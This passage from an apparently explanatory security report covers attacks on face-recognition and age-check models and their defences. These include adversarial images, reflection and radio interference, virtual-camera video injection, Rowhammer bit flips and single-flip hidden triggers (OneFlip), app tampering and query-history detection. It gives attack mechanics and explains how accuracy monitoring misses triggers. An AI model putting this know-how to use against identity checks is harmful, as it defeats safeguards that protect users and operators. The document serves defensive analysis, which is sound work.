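If the model treats a score above 0 as "over 25", a teenager with a score of −0.6 now has 0.4 and passes.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If all the weights have the same absolute value and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01. The chosen pattern changes it a hundred times as much. A model can therefore work well with grainy webcams and still be easy to fool on purpose, so testing it on noisy pictures reveals little about its security.

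Real networks are often close enough to linear over small changes for one step to help the attacker. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one usually works better. The example has about as many pixels as a real aligned face.

Computing the gradient exactly requires full access to the model's weights. An attacker with only query access has to estimate it from the model's predictions. The crudest way is to change one pixel, see how the score changes, restore the pixel and repeat with the next, which takes about 10,000 requests for a single step. Better methods change many pixels at once and need far fewer requests, but they still send a long run of similar pictures, which the host can look for. If the host returns only "yes" or "no", most small changes don't affect the answer, so the attacker has to search near the point where it flips.

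The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker computes the image on other models and tries it on the target. This tends to work because networks that learn the same task from similar photographs often depend on similar patterns. It is less reliable than an attack with full access, but the host sees nothing until the first real attempt. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a mixed approach in which the attacker uses full access to train a program that generates adversarial images, and then no longer needs the model. An intruder who had the weights for a week could keep producing such images after losing access, at least until the company changed its model.

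### From pixels to physical objects

The calculation above assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. But a person in front of a camera can change only what they wear, hold or shine, and the camera then alters how these appear in the image.

*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys tools that prevent recognition, many of them intended to protect privacy. It lists the conditions a physical pattern has to withstand. Printers have a limited range of colours, and the material affects how the pattern reflects light. The wearer moves, turns and stands at different distances, and the lighting changes. The lens then distorts the pattern, the sensor adds noise, and the camera's software adjusts the colours and compresses the file. Patterns designed without accounting for these conditions lose much of their effect.

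The usual remedy is to optimize over many simulated conditions at once. If $t$ stands for one combination of angle, distance, light and camera processing, the attacker minimizes the average similarity

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[S\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the pattern on the object. The result is a pattern that works fairly well in most conditions, instead of perfectly in one. It generally has to be much stronger than an invisible change to pixels, so people nearby may notice it. An unattended webcam in a teenager's bedroom has no people nearby.

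Researchers have put adversarial patterns on glasses, hats, stickers and masks, and have projected them onto faces with visible light. Wei and colleagues also describe 3D-printed facial shapes that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These shapes are both adversarial patterns and false faces, so if a defender assigns those two threats to separate teams, neither team may test for an attack that combines them.

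### Reflections, radio interference and phone screens

Three experiments from 2026 try cheaper ways of disturbing the picture.

The first attack is based on a Victorian stage illusion called Pepper's ghost and required no computation about the target model. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, put a sheet of glass at an angle between a camera and a face, with a tablet lying below it. The camera recorded the face through the glass, overlaid with a reflection of another person's face from the tablet. The glass reflected about 9% of the light, so the reflection would supply about 9% of the picture if both faces were equally bright, and about half if the tablet's face were ten times as bright.

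Fitzsimmons and Czajka recorded 100 identities and took 8,482 frames from the videos, with reflections of varying strength. They ran these through five face matchers. The following results are for a false match rate of 1%:

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the projected person | Frames accepted as an uninvolved third person | Videos with at least one wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
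| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 81% |

ArcFace has by far the worst result in the last column, but all its errors were matches with people unrelated to the attack, never with the person on the tablet. Such errors could help an attacker who will settle for any enrolled identity, but not one trying to open a particular victim's account. Buffalo_l was the weakest against targeted impersonation. The last column also uses a rule that favors the attacker, counting an attack as successful if even one of roughly 85 frames is accepted. A host that requires several frames to agree would probably do better.

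A false match rate of 1% is very lax. The DHS matching tests used one in 10,000, which is a hundred times stricter, and the results in the table would presumably be lower at that rate. MagFace resisted the reflections best, but it rejected 14.8% of genuine comparisons even with no attack.

The claim that the ghost also defeats liveness checks is weak. Three detectors already accepted 94.3%, 89.8% and 95% of frames without any reflection. At full strength, the reflection barely changed the first rate, at 94.5%, and lowered the others to 79.5% and 89.3%. The "live" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which a good liveness detector should have rejected even without the reflection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests with living people would give the same conclusions, but this seems hard to defend for liveness.

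Fitzsimmons and Czajka also tested four detectors of morphs, which are blends of two faces that can match both people. A detector misses a morph when it classifies it as genuine (NIST, *FATE MORPH*). With thresholds set to flag 3% of genuine pictures, the detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames. On ordinary digital morphs, two missed none, one missed 40% and one missed all. The two that did badly on ordinary morphs missed a smaller share of ghosts, so the results partly reflect poor detectors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka had trained them from scratch because they couldn't obtain the standard datasets and models. NIST compares morph detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the rate used here.

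The reflection method is still a plausible way to make face matchers less reliable with household equipment, though it works better for avoiding recognition than for impersonating someone else. ArcFace recognized the original person every time without the reflection, but in only 57% of frames with it, at a false match rate of 5%.

The second experiment, in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), interfered with the camera electronically. The researchers passed a radio-frequency signal through a loop of copper wire held close to an unmodified phone. The signal disturbed the timing of the camera's sensor readout and produced moving coloured stripes across the picture. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, with and without the interference. The equipment, including the phone, cost about $3,400, but the researchers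 estimate that cheaper versions would cost around $400.

The paper's headline result, a rise in the false non-match rate to 100%, applies to only one of the seven matchers, a general-purpose image model called DINOv3. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rate for VeriLook, a commercial product, rose from 0 to 22%. The rates for three others rose by 2 to 2.4 percentage points, from baselines between 5% and 6%. The remaining two, buffalo_l and antelopev2, made no errors with or without interference.

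These numbers are rough because the researchers set each threshold from 1,225 comparisons between different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one comparison. They also compared frames from the same short clip with each other, whereas a deployed system compares a new picture with one the user enrolled earlier. The results therefore measure how much the interference makes a picture vary from moment to moment, but they may not show how well it would prevent recognition at a door.

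Choosing a matcher because it resisted one kind of disturbance is unlikely to protect against the next. Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the best defence is a matcher trained with the ArcFace method, but GhostFaceNet also uses that method and was among the matchers affected. In their other experiment, the ArcFace matcher had the highest rate of wrong acceptances.

Interference mostly makes the system fail to recognize people, so it is more useful for avoiding surveillance than for unlocking someone else's phone. An attacker could also use it to trigger a suspension if the switch reacts to a burst of failures.

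The third experiment does use adversarial optimization. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) computed patterns that a person displays on a smartphone held near the mouth, so that a face-recognition camera no longer recognizes that person. They had no access to the camera's model and couldn't send it enough queries to estimate a gradient, so they chose patterns that lowered the similarity on all three of the open models they used, on the theory that such patterns are more likely to fool the camera's model too.

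Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for 125 attempts per method. The two versions of the new method succeeded in 56% and 48% of attempts against one commercial camera, while three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28%. According to Leonenkova and colleagues, a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern didn't prevent recognition, so the effect isn't simply due to a phone covering part of the face.

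The version that succeeded in 56% of attempts smooths the pattern, as designers of printed patterns do. Leonenkova and colleagues present not smoothing as an advantage of using a screen, but the smoothed version also did slightly better against both online models they tested. With five people and one camera, the difference between 56% and 48% may well be chance. The difference from the older methods is larger and more believable. The experiment covers only evasion, so it provides no evidence that a phone screen could make one person pass for another.

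### Injection attacks

When a website requests a picture, the browser gets it from whatever the operating system lists as a camera. This may be a virtual camera, a program that supplies any video the user chooses. Many people use one for harmless reasons, such as adding a background to video calls. An attacker can also interfere at other points, such as by altering the phone's operating system or replacing the video after the browser receives it.

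Injecting video into the feed gives the attacker control of every pixel. An adversarial image no longer has to work after being printed, lit and filmed, although compression by the browser or the server can still damage it. Most attackers don't need an adversarial image, because they can inject an ordinary video of an adult.

Even a liveness detector that classifies every image correctly could accept a prerecorded video injected into the feed. Suppose the video shows a real adult who sat in front of a real camera last week. It contains no paper texture or screen pattern, and every blink is genuine. The person in it is live, but is not the person now asking for access. The pixels may contain no evidence of whether the video came from this device's camera during this session.

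An active check, where the user must turn their head as instructed, helps against recordings because the attacker can't know the direction in advance. It helps less against software that swaps faces in live video, because the attacker can follow the instruction and the swapped-in face turns too.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes how two people in Shanghai got past the face check on the city's tax system, starting in 2018. They bought high-quality photographs on the black market, animated them so that the faces blinked, and fed in the videos through phones modified to replace the camera's picture. They did not need to steal the face model or learn how it worked. Once in the system, they issued false invoices on behalf of a shell company. MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million.

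Another ATLAS case study covers the mobile identity checks banks use when someone opens an account. The red team of iProov, a company that sells liveness checks, overlaid a victim's face on a tester's in live video and sent the video to a phone, where an app substituted it for the camera feed. The identity check accepted it, and the method could get past both passive and active liveness checks. iProov benefits from publicizing such weaknesses, and the exercise doesn't show how common the attack is. But together with the Shanghai case, it is good evidence that injection works outside the laboratory. The experiments with glass and copper wire don't show this for the attacks they tested.

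Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics see presentation attacks as generally manual and small in scale, while an attacker who can inject false data into a system can do it again in volume. The age-check company therefore has much more reason to start an emergency response when a working injection tool is on sale to teenagers than when one teenager uses a photograph.

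### Detecting virtual cameras

Virtual-camera detection examines the device that supplies the pictures, since the pictures themselves may be flawless. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) describe such a detector in *Virtual camera detection*. They work for Verigram, which develops remote identity checks.

In one method, a web page repeatedly asks the camera to change its picture height and frame rate during a session. Some of the requested heights are ordinary and others are absurd, such as 11 or 10,001 pixels. The page records each request, the setting the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long the change took. A physical camera needs time to reconfigure its hardware, whereas a virtual camera only changes a number in software and sometimes reports a change it hasn't made.

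In one pair of sessions on the same operating system and browser, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one in four of six tests and nearly the same time in the other two. The virtual camera's resolution also never exceeded 640 by 360 pixels, however large a picture the page requested. Because cameras, browsers and phones vary too much for any single test to be enough, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a model to combine the measurements. Their dataset contained 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

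The results show how hard the job is:

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine cameras flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the most lenient setting would flag 29,200 of the age-check company's visitors a day if they were all honest, yet Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as low. Their recommendation to use a lenient setting, with other checks to catch what this one misses, is sounder. They also report that a larger dataset gave noticeably better results, so the table may understate how well a commercial version can perform.

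On the other hand, the test may be easier than real use in one respect. The Linux sessions consisted of 225 attacks and only nine genuine users. A model trained on such data could learn partly to recognize how cameras behave on Linux, and its test score would overstate how well it detects virtual cameras. Genuine Linux users might then have trouble proving their age.

An operator can identify some virtual cameras by name, but in 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions the software was unknown, often because the name was missing or disguised as something like "front".

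The method also misses injection attacks that overwrite the video feed or hijack a session. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues exclude these because they don't involve a virtual camera. A skilled attacker could also falsify the measurements, because the code that collects them runs on the attacker's own computer. The researchers think this would take more effort than it is worth. That may be true for one visit to a gambling site, but the effort could be worthwhile for a fraud as large as the $77 million one in Shanghai.

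A stronger defence would be a form of attestation in which the camera cryptographically signs its pictures. According to Biometric Update, the experts at the European association think camera firmware could do this, but that it is unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams can't sign their pictures, and an age check that refused them all would lose most of its visitors.

### Test standards for injection

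A certificate under ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, so a product can pass with no missed attacks and still have no defence against a virtual camera.

The main specification for injection attacks is the European CEN/TS 18099. The Swedish standards institute's catalogue entry, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026), lists a 2026 edition, which the institute approved on 16 February. It defines the attacks, gives guidance on detecting them and explains how to draw up a test plan, which includes checking that genuine users still get through. That check matters given the figures for virtual cameras. The specification excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO standards cover, and the evaluation of cryptographic hardware.

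Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) describes how one laboratory applies the 2025 edition. The article is sponsored, so it is more useful for learning the procedure than for judging how much the test is needed. Each attack receives points based on factors such as the time and expertise it requires. A level 2 test covers attacks with up to 39 points, as the laboratory's assistant director recalls, and includes virtual webcams and emulated phones. Level 3 goes up to 49 and includes changes to the phone's operating system. An attack's score can fall as tools improve, so a method that scored too high for level 2 one year may fall within it the next. A buyer should therefore ask for a certificate's date and the list of attacks tested, as well as the level.

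The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European specification and is still in development. The laboratory expects it to be published in 2027. Biometric Update reports that ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires injection testing.

Neither kind of certificate covers every attack in this section. Radio interference falls outside the usual definition of a presentation attack, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest adding it to future versions of the standards. An operator concerned about radio interference has to commission a separate test.

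### What reaches the host

An automatic switch can react only to something the host receives. For these attacks, that ranges from clear evidence to nothing:

| Attack | Possible trace on the host | Why the host may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | Texture, glare or edges in the picture | The picture is poor, or the detector has never seen this kind of fake |
| Adversarial image found by trial and error | Many similar requests | The attacker spreads them over time and accounts |
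| Adversarial image computed on another model | One altered picture | There are no earlier attempts to notice |
| Reflection or phone screen | A second face or a phone in the picture | The result looks like an ordinary failure to match |
| Radio interference | Stripes, and repeated failures at one camera | It resembles a broken camera |
| Virtual camera | Odd responses to changes in settings | The page ran no such test, or the attacker falsified the responses |
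| Video replaced elsewhere on the device | Possibly none | Both the picture and the camera's responses can be normal |

Some of this evidence is available only during the visit, when the age-check company's web page can test the camera. When the company deletes photographs under its policy, it also loses the texture, stripes and reflections that an investigator would look for. It can still keep the liveness score, the camera's responses, the time and the outcome, which are enough to show that an unusual number of checks went wrong in the same way.

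The company is more exposed when the model runs inside its app. If the phone takes the picture, makes the prediction and sends only "over 25" to the server, the server receives none of the traces in the table unless the app sends them too. An attacker who controls the phone can then skip the camera and forge the result.

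## Tampering with the model, the app and the result it reports

An attacker who can't fool a model through the camera may be able to change the model or the answer it returns. At the hypothetical age-check company, an attacker could do this in the build system, in storage, in the server's memory, in the code around the model, or in the message that carries the answer to the client's website. With the app, most of these places are on the visitor's own phone.

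### Files, signatures and loading

The simplest way to tamper with a model is to replace its file in storage. A reference hash catches this only if the intruder can't also replace the hash, so a digital signature is safer. The company signs each release with a private key that it keeps outside the storage account, so an intruder who can write to storage can't sign a replacement. Every server checks the signature with the matching public key before it loads the file.

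Both checks show only that the file is the one the company approved, and the company may have approved a bad one. A face model from an outside supplier could contain a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model return a prediction the attacker chose whenever it appears in a picture. The model works normally on every other picture. According to *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025), attackers typically plant a trigger by retraining the model on malicious data. The company would then sign the file, and every later check would pass. The same happens if an intruder controls the build system.

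The signature should cover the model file, the surrounding code and the challenge age. The server should load the same bytes it checked. If it checks the file on disk and then opens it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file in between.

Paul and Zuzak reviewed five commercial machine-learning services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services' protections, such as model signing and container checks, mainly cover the period before deployment and the first verification. After that, the model's weights stay in memory for days or weeks, and changing them there doesn't alter the signed file.

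### How one bit can ruin a model

A Rowhammer attack changes memory without writing to it. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program repeatedly reads one row, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine but doesn't need permission to access the model.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation. One bit, $s$, gives the sign. Five bits form an exponent $E$, which sets the scale, and ten form a fraction $m$, which fills in the digits:

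$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

For a weight of 0.01, the exponent bits are 01000, so $E$ is 8. If the first of them flips to 1, $E$ becomes 24 and the weight grows by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Other flips do much less:

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.01 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.00999 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |
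| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 655 |

A weight of 655 among neighbours of around 0.01 drowns out everything else in its layer, and the later layers then work on nonsense.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in model weights stored on a graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. They hammered four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 and found eight bits that would flip. They tested four of these on five image classifiers, moving the weights in memory for each attempt so that the bit fell in a different weight. Two of the bits lined up with a weight's highest exponent bit. Flipping either one could cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. The other two lined up with bits in the fraction, and flipping them had almost no effect on accuracy.

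These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by more than 99% on average. The attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the weak bits lined up with the top bit of the exponent. Two other graphics cards showed no bit flips.

*GPUHammer* didn't test face models, but the same flip could corrupt an age estimator. A weight of 0.01 that multiplies a value of 10 adds 0.1 years to the estimate before the flip and about 6,550 years after it. A host that checks only whether the estimate is above 25 would then pass everyone. Rejecting any estimate above 120 would prevent this and takes almost no computation.

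In face recognition, the result depends on which photographs pass through the damaged model. If the flipped weight feeds one of the 512 numbers in the embedding, that number dwarfs the others and all new embeddings point in nearly the same direction. A bank that compares a selfie with an embedding stored before the attack then gets a similarity near 0 and rejects every customer. If the bank instead runs both the selfie and the identity-card photograph through the damaged model, it gets a similarity near 1 and accepts everyone.

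A bit flip can't change an 8-bit weight very much, but models with 8-bit weights usually keep a few numbers at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on those numbers. In one classifier, a random flip among them reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip elsewhere didn't reduce it. On a real server, a program with no special privileges brought the median accuracy of all ten tested models to within 2.2% of guessing. The attacker needed to know the model's structure but not its weights.

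### Hidden triggers from a single flip

A hidden trigger is more useful to someone who wants to keep getting past a check than a model that suddenly gets everything wrong, which will soon draw complaints. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to plant a trigger in a running model with Rowhammer on real hardware, but they had to flip several bits. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed to flip only one bit. Their attack, OneFlip, made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on an average of 99.6% of pictures containing the trigger, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 0.06%.

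OneFlip works on the last layer of a classifier, where each category's score is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. The attacker looks for a weight that one flip will increase moderately, such as from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that makes the output behind that weight very large. Suppose the output is 0.5 on an ordinary picture and 10 on one with the pattern, and the correct category scores 12:

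| | Contribution to the attacker's category, ordinary picture | Contribution with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.375 | 7.5 |
| After the flip | 0.75 | 15 |

If nothing else contributes to the attacker's category, it wins only when the bit has flipped and the picture contains the pattern.

According to the attack's project page, George Mason University's *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), the attacker needs a program running on the same computer, memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, detailed knowledge of the model, some sample data, and a way to submit pictures with the trigger. GPUHammer also requires a program on the victim's hardware, specifically a shared graphics card with error correction off. Both were laboratory attacks on general image classifiers, and neither targeted a face system in use. The George Mason page's example of a thief whose glasses make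 a face-recognition system identify him as the chief executive is hypothetical.

The illustration also assumes a system with one output category per person. Most deployed recognition systems return an embedding and have no classification layer, so OneFlip wouldn't work on them without changes. An age check that classifies visitors as "over 25" or "not over 25" is a closer fit for the attack.

The 99.6% success rate is also weak evidence of how often an attacker could flip the chosen bit. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that their positions differ from chip to chip, and that hammering flips other bits too. A trigger that works on one machine can therefore fail on another. Their attack first maps the vulnerable cells of a particular chip, then chooses which parts of the model to place on them. Its success rate was close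 to 90% on three chips with small classifiers. Mapping the cells makes the attack more reliable for someone who can spend time on the target machine beforehand, but a teenager trying to get past an age check seems unlikely to do this.

Monitoring accuracy is a poor way to find a hidden trigger. Suppose the age-check company tests its model each month on 10,000 new photographs of people whose ages it knows, and the model normally gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Chance alone moves that number by about 22 in a typical month. An accuracy loss of 0.06% adds only six errors, too few to stand out from that variation. None of the test photographs contain the attacker's pattern, so the test never sets off the trigger. Complaints won't reveal it either, because the trigger gives wrong answers only to people who want them.

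### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA recommends defending against GPUHammer with error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits beside the data. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in a small block and detects two. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI workloads on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and the check bits take up about 6.5% of the card's memory.

In 2025, the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reported the researchers' warning that attacks with more flips might overwhelm this defence. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the same researchers, overwhelmed it in *GPUThor*. They changed the order and rate of the memory reads and obtained 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards. They found flips on four NVIDIA models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not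 on the newer cards they tried or those with other types of memory.

On an A6000 with error correction turned on, the attack caused about one double flip an hour. The card detects a double flip but can't repair it, so it stops every program and needs a reset. At about 20 minutes per recovery, the card would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. If the age-check company depended on one such card, it would lose about 45,000 predictions a day, so an extortionist could interrupt its service without triggering its kill switch.

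Three flips in one block are worse, because the card can "repair" them into a wrong value without reporting an error. *GPUThor* used one such case to take full control of the host computer. It also did this with double flips on some systems, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Finding usable bits took four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

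Error correction is still worth its overhead, since it stops the single-bit flips in GPUHammer and OneFlip. An operator should also keep strangers' programs off the graphics card. *GPUHammer* notes that renting a whole card, or a hardware partition with its own memory, prevents the sharing that the attack needs. That doesn't help against an intruder who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

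### Checking a model while it runs

The company could hash the weights in memory every ten minutes and compare the result with the signed release. This would catch a flipped bit in any weight, but up to 1,400 predictions could go out before the next check. An intruder with full control of the machine could also make the check report the expected hash. Regularly reloading the weights removes flipped bits, as long as the server reads the weights from disk and not from a copy the operating system kept in memory.

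Known-answer tests check the model without relying on the machine's own report. The company sends pictures through the normal gateway and compares the predictions with ones it recorded when it released the model. It should compare the raw scores, because tampering may not change the final answers. In the OneFlip example above, an ordinary picture still gets the right category after the flip, but the score for the attacker's category rises by 0.375, far more than rounding would explain. A fixed set of test pictures can therefore reveal this kind of tampering even if none of them contains the attacker's trigger.

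A test picture won't reveal a changed weight if the output behind that weight is zero, so the set has to exercise as much of the model as possible. Testing ten pictures a minute would add about 7% to the company's workload. An intruder who learns which pictures are tests can return the recorded answers only for those, so the company should rotate them. Paul and Zuzak add that the most sensitive test inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary, so anyone who sees them may learn where it is.

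Activation monitoring looks at the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, while the model is known to be clean. A small detector then looks for departures from them during use. The results depend heavily on which bits have flipped:

| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Attacks missed |
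|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

This pattern makes sense, since the flips that do the most damage disturb the model most. But the tests cover only attacks that ruin accuracy, not ones that plant a hidden trigger. OneFlip also flips an exponent bit, but one chosen to disturb ordinary pictures as little as possible, so the first row probably overstates how well the monitor would catch it.

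The false-alarm rate would also be a problem for an automatic switch. For single random flips it was 4.2%, and if that applied to each prediction, the age-check company would get 8,400 false alarms a day. The overhead looks modest, at about 10% more time per prediction and less than 3% more energy. However, Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with a large software detector and estimated the overhead from a circuit design for a much smaller one. The *BARE-AI* figures therefore don't show that the smaller detector catches attacks as well as the larger one. The monitor would also have to be part of the chip, so a company that rents ordinary servers couldn't use it.

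The same is true of the checker in *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which repairs weights as the processor reads them. It hides check bits in the least important digits of other weights and scatters them according to a secret key, so it needs no extra memory. Simulated models stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong. This result assumes that errors affect only the protected layers, but an attacker might also corrupt the weights that hold the check bits.

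On a small device such as a door lock, power use can also reveal tampering. Paul and Zuzak measured the current drawn by a microcontroller over five predictions per test case. They detected every altered model in 1,600 test cases, with no false alarms. Their method needs a sensor on the circuit and a reference recording from a clean device. Cloud customers can't use it because they have no access to the server's power supply.

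### Models inside apps

When the model runs on a phone, most of these attacks are unnecessary because the attacker owns the device. They can unpack the app, copy the model, replace it with one that always returns "adult", or change the code that reads its output.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone, 41% of which had no protection for it. For apps that encrypted their models, the researchers ran the app and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted model. This simple method extracted models from 66% of those apps. Many of the models did face recognition or liveness checks, and 18 of them appeared in 347 apps, because developers often license the same model from the same supplier. These figures are six years old and may not describe current apps, but an app still has to decrypt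 a model before using it.

The app's code can be a weaker point than the model. *The Living Dead*, a 2023 conference talk by Wang, Luo and Lau, examined 18 software kits that Android developers use to add face recognition and found that 11 were insecurely designed or implemented. In some, the phone's owner could lower the liveness threshold or remove some, and sometimes all, of the required head movements. In others, the phone sent the liveness result and the photograph separately, so an attacker could pass the liveness check with their own face and then substitute the victim's photograph. Encrypting the result did not prevent this if the photograph could still be replaced.

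Wang and colleagues trace much of this to the amount of data that a server-based liveness check has to upload. It needs a video, which has about a hundred times as many frames as the one to three pictures that a phone-based check sends. Many apps therefore check liveness on the phone and compare faces on the server, so the server relies on the liveness result sent by the phone.

The standard remedy is to bind the parts of the message together. The server sends a number $n$ that it will accept only once, and the phone returns the result $r$ and the photograph $M$ with a code computed from all three and a secret key $k$:

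$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, r, M)$$

If someone without the key changes the photograph or the result, the code no longer matches, and a resent old message fails because its number has expired. This stops tampering between the phone and the server, but the phone's owner can still change the result before the app computes the code, or extract the key if the app stores it in ordinary memory.

### Privacy and control on the user's device

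In February 2026, the chat platform Discord announced age checks for users who wanted adult content or looser safety settings. The face check runs on the user's device, and Discord receives only an age group. Within days, 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reported on a browser tool that let users control a 3D model of a man instead of scanning their own face. Its creator said it got past the check. The outlet had earlier reported that children used photographs of Donald Trump and a video-game character to pass the age check in a virtual-reality game, which had the same age-check supplier as Discord, k-ID.

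These methods show the check a false face, as the attacks through the camera and the video feed do, and don't alter the model. They are still relevant here because Discord receives only an age group, so it can't examine the face for signs of computer graphics or run a better model on it later.

Discord has strong reasons to accept this. In 2025, attackers broke into its outside customer-support system and obtained the government IDs, selfies and other sensitive information of roughly 70,000 users, according to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes mandatory age checks. Keeping face scans on users' devices prevents their theft from a server. Later in February, Discord delayed its worldwide launch and said it would require every supplier of face-based age estimates to work entirely on the device. EFF reports that one supplier, Persona, didn't meet this condition. It adds that users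 can do little to verify such promises, because the software is closed and outside audits are limited.

This seems a reasonable choice for a chat platform, because a teenager who gets past the check sees content meant for adults, while a leaked passport can harm its owner for years. A bank opening an account has more to lose from a forged result and already holds its customers' identity documents, so it has a better case for running the check on its own servers. The age-check company serves both kinds of client and could offer the app's result only to those with less to lose.

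### Attestation

Attestation gives a server some evidence about a device it doesn't control. The server sends a fresh random number. A protected part of the device signs the number and a measurement of the software the device has loaded, with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the release it expects. Most phones offer this remote check, but desktop browsers don't.

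Attestation is much stronger than an app's own search for signs of tampering, because the phone's owner can change the app. Wang and colleagues list public tools that hide a modified phone from such searches. Attestation depends on keys that the owner isn't supposed to have access to.

In 2025, teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to recover attestation keys from processors with protected areas for sensitive work. Anyone who has such a key can sign false evidence that looks genuine. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, so they matter little in a data centre the company trusts, but they are a serious threat if the machine is a kiosk or belongs to the person under suspicion.

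Even genuine attestation evidence usually describes the software only at the moment it started, so a bit that flips an hour later doesn't change the evidence. An unmodified app can also still receive false video. Requiring attestation excludes some honest people, such as those with old phones or with operating systems they installed themselves.

A failed attestation is therefore a good reason for the age-check company to refuse that phone's result and ask the visitor for other proof, but it isn't evidence of tampering with the model on the company's servers. A mismatch in the hash of the server's weights is much more serious, because every visitor's prediction depends on those weights. The company needs to decide beforehand how the switch will respond to a mismatch.

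## Detecting an attack in progress

An attacker who searches for an adversarial image by trial and error sends every attempt to the host, which can sometimes detect the search before it succeeds. Someone who breaks into the server leaves traces in files, processes and logins, which a detector that examines only images will miss.

### How query-history detection works

Query-history detection compares each new request with earlier ones. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, described a detector that handles each request in four steps:

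1. It makes a fingerprint of the picture. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, so that very small changes disappear, and lays the rows of pixels end to end. It then slides a window along them and computes a hash of the values in each window, mixed with a secret number. It keeps 50 of these hashes.
2. It stores the fingerprint alongside those of every other user.
3. It finds the earlier fingerprint that shares the most hashes with the new one.
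4. It flags the request if the two share more than 25.

The toy example below uses pictures of eight pixels. The detector divides each pixel value by 50 and drops the remainder. It then keeps all six windows of three consecutive pixels and flags a request that shares more than three windows with an earlier request.

| Request | Pixel values | After rounding | Windows shared with closest earlier request |
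|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker's starting picture | 112, 118, 131, 160, 171, 183, 64, 70 | 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 | None stored yet |
| 2. Honest visitor's selfie | 40, 45, 90, 210, 220, 130, 125, 20 | 0 0 1 4 4 2 2 0 | 0 |
| 3. Attacker's second try | 114, 116, 133, 158, 173, 181, 66, 68 | 2 2 2 3 3 3 1 1 | 6 (flagged) |
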